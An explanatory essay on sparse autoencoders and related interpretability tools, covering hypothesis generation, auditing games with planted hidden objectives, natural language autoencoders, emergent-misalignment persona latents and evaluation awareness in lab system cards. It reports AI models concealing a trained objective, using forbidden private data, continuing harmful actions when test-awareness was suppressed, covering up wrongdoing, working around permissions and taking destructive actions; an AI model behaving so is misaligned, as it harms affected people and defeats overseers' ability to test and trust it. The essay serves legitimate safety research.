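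*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* compares its method with baselines that include selecting embedding coordinates without an SAE, prompting a language model for hypotheses, topic models (which group words that tend to occur together) and short sequences of words. On artificial datasets with known answers, the paper reports an F1 score at least 0.06 higher than the baselines'. On real data, more of the method's hypotheses were statistically significant, and raters found them more helpful. Because the baselines include a language model, these results are stronger evidence than a comparison with raw coordinates alone would be.

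A latent can predict the target without explaining it. For example, one latent from US Congress speeches responds to North Dakota and its communities. Such a latent could predict a speaker's party merely because of who represented the state at the time. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to such cases. It lets the researcher name other variables, such as the speaker's state, and keep only latents that improve a prediction that already uses those variables. This still doesn't prove causation, since the researcher may have missed a relevant variable.

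The same approach can reveal problems in the data that developers use to train models, such as human ratings of model responses. Peng and colleagues describe a study by Movva and others, which found that raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability.

### Comparing collections of text

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used latents to describe whole collections of texts. They passed each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which latents of an existing SAE fired anywhere in the text. The reader doesn't have to be the model that wrote the text, so researchers can use one SAE to compare answers from many models.

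To find what was distinctive about one model, they scored each latent by the share of that model's answers on which it fired, minus the highest share among the other models. If a latent for clarifying questions fires on 30% of one model's answers and on 8%, 10% and 12% of three others', its score is 18 percentage points. They then rewrote the labels of the 200 highest-scoring latents, had a language model turn those labels into at most ten hypotheses, and had another language model check each hypothesis against every answer.

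One result was that xAI's Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions more often than nine other leading models. For example, when given a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended with the question of how many had left "the basket", it replied that the riddle had never mentioned a basket.

Jiang and colleagues compared the SAE with two pipelines they built, in which a language model read pairs of answers to the same prompt and proposed differences. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average, and the language-model pipelines cost two to eight times as much. SAEs save the most when comparing many models, because the reader model has to process each model's answers only once, even though ten models can form 45 pairs.

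The SAE also had an advantage in finding concepts that occur together unexpectedly. Jiang and colleagues measured this with normalised pointwise mutual information, which for two latents is

NPMI = log(p₁₂ / (p₁p₂)) / (−log p₁₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of texts on which each latent fires, and p₁₂ is the share on which both do. Suppose that, in a collection of 1,000 texts, a latent for Croatian fires on ten and a latent for emojis fires on those ten and ten others. If the two were independent, they would both fire on about 0.2 texts on average. The actual overlap of ten is 50 times that, and the NPMI is 0.85. Latents for dogs and pets would score high too, so Jiang and colleagues ignored pairs whose labels had similar meanings.

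In one test, researchers hid ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian text with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the correlations. A language model that read all the texts found them when the texts were in some orders but missed them in others, even with sampling randomness turned off.

These results depend on the language model used for comparison, mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-cost model from 2025. Current models are much stronger, and nobody has repeated the test with them. The SAE also lacked descriptions for about 4,000 of its 65,536 latents. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because Goodfire, which released the SAE, had removed many latents for harmful content, and an auditor looking for such content would need those latents.

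### Flaws that other methods also found

SAEs seem well suited to checking a dataset for flaws, because spurious patterns are ones the dataset's creators did not intend. In work by Smith and colleagues and by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE latents exposed flaws in the data used for probes, but both teams acknowledged that other methods could have found these flaws too.

Marks concludes that when a simpler method does as well as an SAE, the experiment is weaker evidence for SAEs than it seemed, and the task may not have needed interpretability at all. Which conclusion matters more depends on the simpler method. A linear probe inspected for spurious correlations is arguably an interpretability tool too, so its success mainly weakens the case for SAEs. The case for interpretability more generally is weakened when a plain search of the training data works as well, because that doesn't require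 looking inside the model.

In the same online discussion, one participant compared SAEs with clustering, another method that sorts data without labels, and wasn't sure that SAEs generate hypotheses better than methods that don't need access to the model's activations. Marks agreed with most of this. Comparisons by Movva and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues partly answer the question for text datasets, but a tool that finds patterns in texts may not be as good at finding a model's objectives.

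### Matching theorems across proof languages

Another task without labels is matching corresponding items in two collections. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used mathematical problems written in four proof languages, which let a computer check each step of a proof. Given a problem in one of them, Lean 4, the method had to rank the same problem first among all the statements in another language. They removed names, comments and proofs, leaving only the mathematics.

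They averaged each latent's value over the tokens of a statement and multiplied it by a rarity weight,

log(N / (1 + n))

where N is the number of statements and n is the number on which the latent fires. With 1,000 statements, a latent that fires on 999 of them gets a weight of zero, while one that fires on nine gets a weight of 4.6. They then ranked the candidates by cosine similarity.

The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the right statement comes first, ½ if it comes second and ¼ if it comes fourth. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, along with a test on matching programs in seven programming languages:

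| Task | Text overlap | Ordinary activations | SAE, unweighted | SAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.882 | 0.961 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Program code | 0.468 | 0.454 | 0.449 | 0.464 |

The gains over ordinary activations were large for Metamath and HOL Light, whose notation looks very different from Lean's. Program code showed almost no gain, and with Llama-3.1-8B the SAE did slightly worse than ordinary activations (0.442 against 0.451). Programs for the same task often share variable names, so comparing their text works about as well as any other method.

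Ordinary activations are a weak baseline for Metamath, however. Comparing words and characters without a language model scored 0.615, so the SAE's advantage is 0.046 over the best simple method, compared with 0.45 over ordinary activations. For HOL Light, its advantage over the best simple method is a more convincing 0.157. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which Alibaba trained specifically to retrieve texts, scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on the mathematical tasks. Yang and colleagues point out that it may have memorised matching statements from its training data. They also argue that such models depend on labelled pairs, which their own method doesn't need.

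Without the rarity weights, the SAE did worse than ordinary activations on all three mathematical tasks. The reason was a latent described as "mathematical or programming notation", which fires on 99% of tokens in a large collection of ordinary text. Before weighting, this latent was among the five largest contributors to 99% of the correct matches. After weighting, it was not among the top five for any of them. On one problem about rounding numbers down, the right statement ranked seventh with ordinary activations, 131st with the unweighted SAE and first with the weighted one. After weighting, a latent for floor and rounding operations contributed most.

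Yang and colleagues also tried a random dictionary with the same size, sparsity and weighting. It did worse than ordinary activations on every task, scoring 0.146 for Metamath. This test therefore separates learned latents from random ones much more clearly than interpretability scores do.

### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and other Anthropic researchers tested discovery in a setting closer to safety work by training a model to have a secret aim and asking teams to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5 and describes its training.

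The first stage trained the model on invented documents about a nonexistent research paper attributed to the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, while others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. The original study found that the model also acted on preferences that appeared only in the documents, so it had the general aim of doing whatever it had learned that reward models favour.

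Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective, using SAEs, behavioural tests and analysis of the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

SAEs helped investigators trace odd behaviour to the invented documents. But Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds texts similar in meaning to a query, was a good baseline for the same task. It needs neither an SAE nor access to the model's activations. He took this as evidence that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised.

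Bricken and other Anthropic researchers then gave the task to AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the suspect model, but they failed with an SAE whose training data lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the SAE may work mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating data, and that it may have no latent for a concept that is rare in its training data. The second problem fits evidence that SAEs recover common features much more reliably than rare ones.

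*AuditBench* (2026) extended this kind of exercise to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal the behaviour. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that used other language models to write varied prompts and needed only the answers of the model under investigation. Tools for inspecting a model's internals sometimes helped, but were less effective.

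Some tools in *AuditBench* produced good evidence when tested alone but did not make the auditing agent more successful. The agent can fail to choose the right tool, to recognise the relevant part of its output, or to follow it up. So even if an SAE has a latent for the hidden behaviour, an auditor may not find it.

### Turning activations into sentences

Finding the right latent is hard partly because there are so many to read. An SAE with 100 active latents per token produces a million latent values for a transcript of 10,000 tokens. Anthropic researchers called studying transcripts this way "unwieldy", because many latents concern syntax or particular words. They tried averaging the activations over each turn of a conversation before applying an SAE, so that each turn has only one set of latents.

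Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, replace the list of latents with a paragraph of text. An NLA uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training compares the two vectors. It teaches the reconstructor to reduce the difference and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that make reconstruction easier.

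The loss is the average of ‖x − x̂‖², which is also the first term of an SAE's loss. The NLAs in the study explained 60 to 80% of the variance. An SAE can only combine latents from a fixed dictionary, while a description can express any combination of ideas that fits in a few hundred tokens.

The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and some early runs produced garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore started by training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They also paraphrased the finished descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. These changes lowered reconstruction quality only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

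They also tested whether the descriptions are causally connected to the output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet that usually ends in "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some altered lines were odd.

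#### False details

NLAs often make false claims about the text the model is reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the passage did not mention. General themes were right more often than names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

False details can survive training because they may still lower the reconstruction error. Suppose an activation is (4, 3), and the reconstructor turns "Korean history" into (2, 0) and "a Korean king" into (4, 1). The second description lowers the squared error from 13 to 4, even if the passage mentions no king. This fits the finding that deleting false but related claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. Deleting true claims harmed it most, but the differences were too noisy to identify individual errors.

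A reader can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but cannot do the same for a claim that the model suspects a test or is hiding something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means. An SAE leaves less room for false claims of this kind because its latents are simple functions of the activation. A latent's description can be wrong, but it is the same every time the latent fires, so people can test it in advance.

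#### The audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model with the hidden objective. Depending on the condition, the agent could talk to the model, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the training data. They trained the NLA and the SAE only on general text, without the invented documents. To win, the agent had to show that the model knew its odd habits exploited known biases of reward models, not just find the habits.

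Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that without access to the training data, agents won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the audited model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's output described this as a known bias of reward models.

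SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. The third step from readable to useful failed here because the SAEs had latents for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting those habits, which was the concept the auditor needed.

Searching the data remained a strong method. Agents that could search the pretraining texts often typed "reward model" or something similar and found the invented documents almost at once. An NLA did not help them further. Agents that could also search the data from later stages of training did worse, because they expected the cause to be in that data and searched mainly there instead of in the pretraining texts. An NLA did raise the success rate of these agents.

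The comparison between NLAs and SAEs is slightly uneven because both models in the NLA started as copies of the suspect model, whose weights already held information from the invented documents. The SAE had no such source. The verbaliser might therefore have repeated information from its weights instead of decoding the activation. But NLAs from a later layer described specific habits without mentioning reward models. If the weights alone explained the result, the choice of layer should have mattered less.

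The scoring may also have helped NLAs a little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a rule crediting evidence from the model's internals, because the older rules favoured evidence from training data. The new rule seems reasonable, and it applied to SAEs too. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, so they helped by letting agents connect the habits to a cause.

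NLAs also require a lot of compute. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description has about 500 tokens, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about five million tokens. SAEs and linear probes would need much less compute to run on every token, but monitoring with them is only useful if someone knows what to look for.

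### Ordinary neurons as tools

Several recent studies suggest that a model's own neurons are interpretable. If so, an auditor might not need to train any of these tools. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested neurons on detection, steering and auditing. An active neuron in an MLP block adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the model's activations. That vector can serve as a steering direction, much like the decoder direction of an SAE latent.

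A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their descriptions, the texts that activate them most and the words they promote, without labelled examples. The chosen neurons usually detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar texts, though trained classifiers were better in most cases. For steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods.

For auditing, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. The models had several kinds of planted behaviour:

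- a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it sees a particular trigger
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much broader misbehaviour
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that appear to have nothing to do with it

The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Neurons suit this comparison because each one keeps its place in the network during fine-tuning, while two separately trained SAEs may not have matching latents. However, the auditor needs a copy of the model from before it acquired the behaviour, which a developer would normally have but an outside auditor might not. The comparison would also be less informative about a behaviour that arose during pretraining.

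### What planted behaviours can show

An auditing game has a known answer, so researchers can compare tools fairly and see where each one fails. Without a planted objective, nobody could have known that the SAE had latents for the habits but none for their cause. Knowing the answer also lets researchers count how often an agent succeeds, which they can't do when auditing an ordinary model if nobody knows what there is to find.

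The success rates may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. The hidden objective came from documents that described it in plain words, so the model had a concept for it and a search could find those documents. Anthropic points out that a real problem may come from extremely rare data, or from no specific data at all. *AuditBench* supports this concern, since models trained on documents about a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. On the other hand, researchers had trained these models to conceal their behaviour, and a natural fault may not be hidden at all.

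Jiang and colleagues found one such natural fault in Tulu 3, an open model. Mathematical questions in a particular format made it add "I hope it is correct" to its answers, a behaviour it had learned from its training data. Anyone can confirm this by prompting the model, but a hidden motive is harder to confirm because the same behaviour can fit several explanations.

The hidden-objective game always included a planted objective, so it can measure how often auditors miss one but not how often they report one that isn't there. Such false positives matter for a tool like an NLA, which sometimes invents details. To measure them, researchers would have to include models with nothing planted in them and count how often the auditor still reports a hidden motive.

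A low success rate also limits what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and an audit would detect an existing one 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.085 / 0.985, or 8.6%. Ten independent audits that all found nothing would reduce it to about 2%, but repeated audits with the same tool are not independent if the tool misses the objective for the same reason each time.

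## What laboratories have used in safety work

OpenAI and Anthropic have also used SAEs to investigate model misbehaviour with unknown causes. These investigations come closest to the use SAE researchers originally had in mind. Several include strong causal tests, but few compare the SAE with another method of reaching the same finding.

### A latent for a "toxic persona"

Researchers first observed emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, in models trained to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that it also occurs in models trained on incorrect data from other fields, in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and in models without safety training.

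To find the cause, they compared a model before and after the harmful fine-tuning. Two later OpenAI posts, Dupre la Tour and Mossing's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025) and *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describe the procedure:

1. Train an SAE with about two million latents on a middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o.
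2. Measure the latents' activity in the model before and after fine-tuning, and keep those that changed most.
3. Steer with each of these latents, generate many answers, and have a language model grade them for misalignment.

The second step is needed because steering with all two million latents would take too much compute. Using one SAE for both models also avoids having to match latents between separately trained SAEs.

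Several of the latents that became more active seemed to represent kinds of bad character, which the researchers called misaligned personas. The most effective for steering was a "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made a well-behaved model misbehave, and subtracting it made a misaligned model behave better. The second result is more informative because adding a direction can cause misbehaviour through a mechanism that the fine-tuned model never uses. OpenAI later examined the latents that had become less active and found several related to helpful assistants. Steering experiments linked these latents to good behaviour.

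The toxic persona latent could also distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before the problem showed in the models' answers. This is plausible because sampling can easily miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its answers, a test of 100 answers has a 37% chance of finding nothing, while a latent can become more active well before the answers change. A linear probe might give the same early warning once researchers have one misaligned model to train it on.

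To repair the models, the researchers could steer away from the latent. But fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, which doesn't require an SAE, also reversed the misalignment, even when the data was unrelated to alignment. No product decision depended on the study, because the researchers had made these models misaligned on purpose.

#### Other routes to the same finding

The persona result is one of the better replicated findings in SAE research. A researcher in an Anthropic fellowship programme found similar latents in Llama and Qwen models in May 2025 and, after learning of OpenAI's work, published them as *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025). Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the comparison on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Harmful fine-tuning strengthened latents for jailbreak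 personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single latents made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text related to these latents. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents, which suggests that the personas come partly from ordinary human writing.

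Researchers have also reached this result without SAEs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that separately trained misaligned models share nearly the same direction in their activations. The study itself extracted a persona subspace, a small set of directions, before any misaligned model existed. It compared interventions on this subspace with interventions on random subspaces of the same size, because changing several directions at once can alter a model's behaviour whatever they represent.

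This agreement between methods makes the finding more credible, but it weakens the claim that SAEs were necessary. The SAE added a description of the change in separate, readable parts. Researchers can use a single direction that separates aligned from misaligned models to control the behaviour without learning that sarcasm or villains are involved.

### Tracing bad answers to latents

OpenAI's procedure can miss the cause, because the latents that change most during fine-tuning may not be responsible for the misbehaviour. It also requires a well-behaved version of the same model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing addressed both problems with attribution, the kind of slope-based estimate that SHIFT uses to find latents that affect an output. They gave a misbehaving model the same prompts repeatedly, paired its bad answers with its good ones, and looked for latents that made the bad ones more likely.

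Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, d a latent's decoder direction, and g the slope of the loss on the answer with respect to the activation. The attribution is

δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

The attribution estimates how much the loss on the answer would rise if the activation contained only an average amount of d, whereas SHIFT's estimate sets the latent to zero. If the attribution is 0.4 for a bad answer and −0.2 for a good answer to the same prompt, the difference between them is 0.6. A latent at its average value has an attribution of zero because it didn't contribute to this answer, even if turning it up could produce bad answers.

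They tried this on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information, and they tested it with 35 pairs of answers. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they tested it with 148 pairs. In both cases, the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 whose activity differed most between models. The latents chosen by attribution also had a larger average effect.

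The same latent ranked first in attribution for both misalignment and undesirable validation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it "provocative" because it activates on heated political writing and steering with it produces violent or extreme rhetoric. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Part of the increase in misalignment would be expected from any latent that produces violent language. The attribution ranking is better evidence because they calculated it from answers the model gave without steering. Few people would have guessed that general misalignment and excessive agreement share a cause, so this is a good example of using an SAE to find a new hypothesis.

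Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared two ways of choosing latents, with random latents as a control, but they tested no other set of directions, so the experiment does not show that SAE directions are better than others for this purpose. The formula uses only the SAE's decoder directions, which served as a long list of candidates. The vectors that a model's own neurons add to its activations could be used in the same formula.

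### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and awareness of being tested

Anthropic releases each major model with a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0%. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) attribute the drop to the model becoming much better at recognising tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model can express this awareness in its answers or reasoning, or represent it internally without mentioning it.

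Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to measure a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. The researchers compared the model's activations on honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, at different stages of training. Some SAE latents had become more active on these scenarios, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". The researchers also used directions that did not come from an SAE. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that these came from contrasting pairs of prompts that presented a scenario as fictional or real.

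They then steered against these directions during automated audits, in which another AI system sets up scenarios and observes the model. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had to build a content filter and could get a better result by using private data marked "do not use". It normally left the data out, but with the "fake or suspicious content" latent inhibited, it used the data while writing that doing so broke the rules. In another scenario, the model ran a mine whose waste was poisoning villages downstream. It normally wrote that this looked like a test and stopped, but with the latent inhibited, it continued to maximise production after a clinic reported 47 cases of poisoning.

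Single transcripts vary by chance, but Anthropic also found overall that inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness made unethical behaviour more common. The rate never exceeded that of the earlier models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic notes that this result could occur without strategic deception, since detecting a test might prompt the model to apply its ethical principles.

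#### How much the latents explained

An intervention on a latent can work even if the latent has little to do with the model's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic's researchers therefore tested whether four relevant latents could predict which answers would be misaligned, using ten answers to each of 100 honeypot prompts. They used an earlier version of the model because so many of the finished model's answers mentioned a possible test that too few others were left.

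Among answers that did not mention a test, the latents predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly. They did even worse when the researchers read them only on the prompt, before the model began to answer. The steering result shows that these representations can affect alignment, but Anthropic concluded that the latents account for only a small part of the variation in behaviour.

#### Which tool deserves the credit

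Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that subtracting a steering vector for evaluation awareness revealed a misalignment rate of about 8%. They say that interpretability researchers thereby repaired a safety test that had stopped working. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about the same programme, Nanda concludes that simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

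The SAE helped the researchers find which representations had grown during training without having to name them first, and it supplied the latent with one of the most notable effects. But they already had a reason to look for evaluation awareness, because Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. They could also steer against this awareness using the contrasting prompts, without an SAE.

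The investigation changed how Anthropic interpreted its tests. The researchers called for more realistic scenarios and recommended making the examination of a model's internals a standard part of safety testing before release. Anthropic still released Sonnet 4.5 and judged it very likely to be among the most trustworthy systems available.

### From single latents to routine monitoring

By April 2026, this kind of analysis had become a larger part of Anthropic's assessments. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview covered the model's unspoken awareness of being evaluated, the effects of inhibiting that awareness, and its unspoken awareness of being graded during training. It also described cases of the model covering up wrongdoing, including a workaround it had found for its permissions.

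*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, reports that Anthropic trained an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers and used attribution to find the latents that mattered. The latents' labels included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These labels can help an investigator choose which transcripts to read. They are weaker evidence about the model's motives, because a latent labelled "avoiding suspicion" might respond to text about suspicion without influencing the model's behaviour.

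Besides SAEs, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these autoencoders helped diagnose problems and revealed unspoken awareness of being evaluated, which other methods then confirmed. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. Such evidence would help separate mistakes from knowing violations. But the card's summary refers to interpretability in general, so the finding can't count as a result for SAEs.

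The clearest change in an official risk judgement came in September 2026, when Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. People learned about those incidents from the models' actions, not from sparse autoencoder features.

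#### A higher score with an unclear meaning

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's newest models on 9 November. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge then scored several internal states from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the tools connected the state to a particular choice the model made. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored at least 6 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

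cheema argues that Anthropic's wording leaves the true frequency unclear, and that the card gives almost no estimate of whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The size of the effect could matter a great deal. Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of the transcripts in which awareness plays no role, and never in the other 43%. The overall rate is then 0.57%. If it would have misbehaved in 1% of those transcripts too without awareness, the true rate is 1%, which is not very different. But if awareness arises mostly in the most tempting scenarios, where the model would otherwise misbehave 10% of the time, the true rate is 4.9%.

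Steering, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, is one imperfect way to estimate the missing number, because suppressing a latent for suspicious content may also make a model less careful about real fraud. More realistic tests avoid that problem, but they become harder to build as models get better at recognizing tests.

### What these investigations leave out

In the investigations that used steering, researchers drew a possible explanation from a latent and then tested it with an experiment, which is a sound approach. The test matters because an SAE provides so many possible explanations. If only one in a thousand of OpenAI's two million latents had a label that sounded like misconduct, there would still be about 2,000 of them, and some would be active in almost any transcript. A suggestive label alone is therefore weak evidence. The explanation is much better supported when changing the latent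 changes the behaviour, as with the toxic persona.

However, confirming an explanation doesn't show how much the SAE helped. To measure that, a laboratory would need a second team with the same skill and time to work on the same problem without an SAE. If both teams found the cause, the SAE might have saved time or made no difference. Auditing games can include this comparison, but a laboratory preparing a release has little reason to investigate everything twice. It could still record what the investigators suspected before they looked at any latents, which would take almost no effort.

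Selection is another problem, because a company is more likely to describe a latent that explained something than the many hours spent on latents that didn't. Outside researchers also can't repeat the Claude experiments, because Anthropic doesn't release the models' weights. The persona study is stronger in this respect, since other researchers found the same thing in open models.

Reusing a trained SAE takes little effort. This is a reasonable argument for keeping SAEs available, even without proof that they beat the alternatives, but a much weaker one for building a research programme around them.

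### Three changes of priority

Researchers who have spent years on SAEs know about unpublished failures, so what they choose to work on is informative. But that choice is only evidence of their judgement, and it also depends on their skills, their employers and their other options.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research after disappointing results on harmful intent, and speculated that the field had put too much effort into such research. Smith and colleagues had reasoned that if SAEs were going to achieve ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. The team kept SAEs as a tool and was most hopeful about using them to explore puzzling failures. It wanted future work to focus on known flaws such as absorption, or on reducing the computation SAEs need, rather than on better reconstruction at a given sparsity. Smith and colleagues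 admitted that it is very hard to tell which flaws are fundamental and which are fixable.

DeepMind's decision is only partly independent evidence, because the team cited studies of probing, steering and unlearning by Kantamneni, Wu, Farrell and their colleagues as well as its own probing experiment. Treating the decision as entirely separate from those studies would count their results twice.

In December 2025, the team extended the argument from SAEs to interpretability as a whole. Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that reverse-engineering a model almost completely still seemed far out of reach. They proposed "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers start from a safety problem, try simple methods first, and measure progress on a proxy task, an objective test where success would indicate real progress on the larger problem. One of their examples was suppressing evaluation awareness.

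One research team used its own SAE work as a warning. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged progress largely by reconstruction and sparsity, but nobody could say what a somewhat lower error meant in practice. The team felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. It learned much more from tests on practical tasks, even when the results were negative. The team did not conclude that ambitious work was useless or should stop, and it considered the promise of the new approach a stronger argument for that approach than the failures of the old one.

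Anthropic changed its priorities later, and in June 2026 its researchers were still developing new kinds of SAE (*Circuits Updates*, 2026). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained that the interpretability team had historically concentrated on decomposing models into readable components to understand them fully. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise.

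Lindsey considers the change urgent, partly because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If these trends continue, people who read only what models write will miss more. Models have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, so investigators increasingly need to know what led a model to make a particular decision.

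These would be good reasons to change priorities even if decomposition were going well, so Anthropic's decision is weaker evidence against SAEs than DeepMind's, which followed directly from poor results. Anthropic's decision does indicate that its team did not expect full decomposition to answer its most urgent questions soon enough. Both laboratories still want to study models' internals, so neither decision supports relying only on the text models produce.

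### The case for ambitious decomposition

Advocates of full understanding want guarantees that partial tools can't give. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, and that a huge number are possible. If people could look inside a model properly, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. They might also be able to use AI in finance and other fields where a few mistakes could be very harmful.

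This kind of benefit may not arrive gradually. Suppose a model has 20 separate mechanisms that could cause a disaster, and a method has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 20 is only about 12%. If the chance of finding each one is 99%, the chance of finding them all is about 82%. A method could therefore look useless for guarantees until it was nearly complete, which is a possible answer to the demand that ambitious work be useful today. But a method that will never be nearly complete may look just as useless for years.

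Cammarata argues that the goal is closer than most people think. Early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1. Cammarata finds that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in models with the same size and training data but improved architectures. Cammarata is also optimistic about most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters, and proposes that AI agents run large-scale experiments on neurons and their connections.

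That programme is ambitious and does not use SAEs. Cammarata criticises starting from a list of supposed features and designing ever more sophisticated reconstruction objectives to extract them, usually while ignoring the original network. If this criticism is right, poor results for SAEs are weak evidence about whether people can fully understand a model, because SAEs were never needed for that. Progress on full understanding would also give no particular reason to continue with SAEs.

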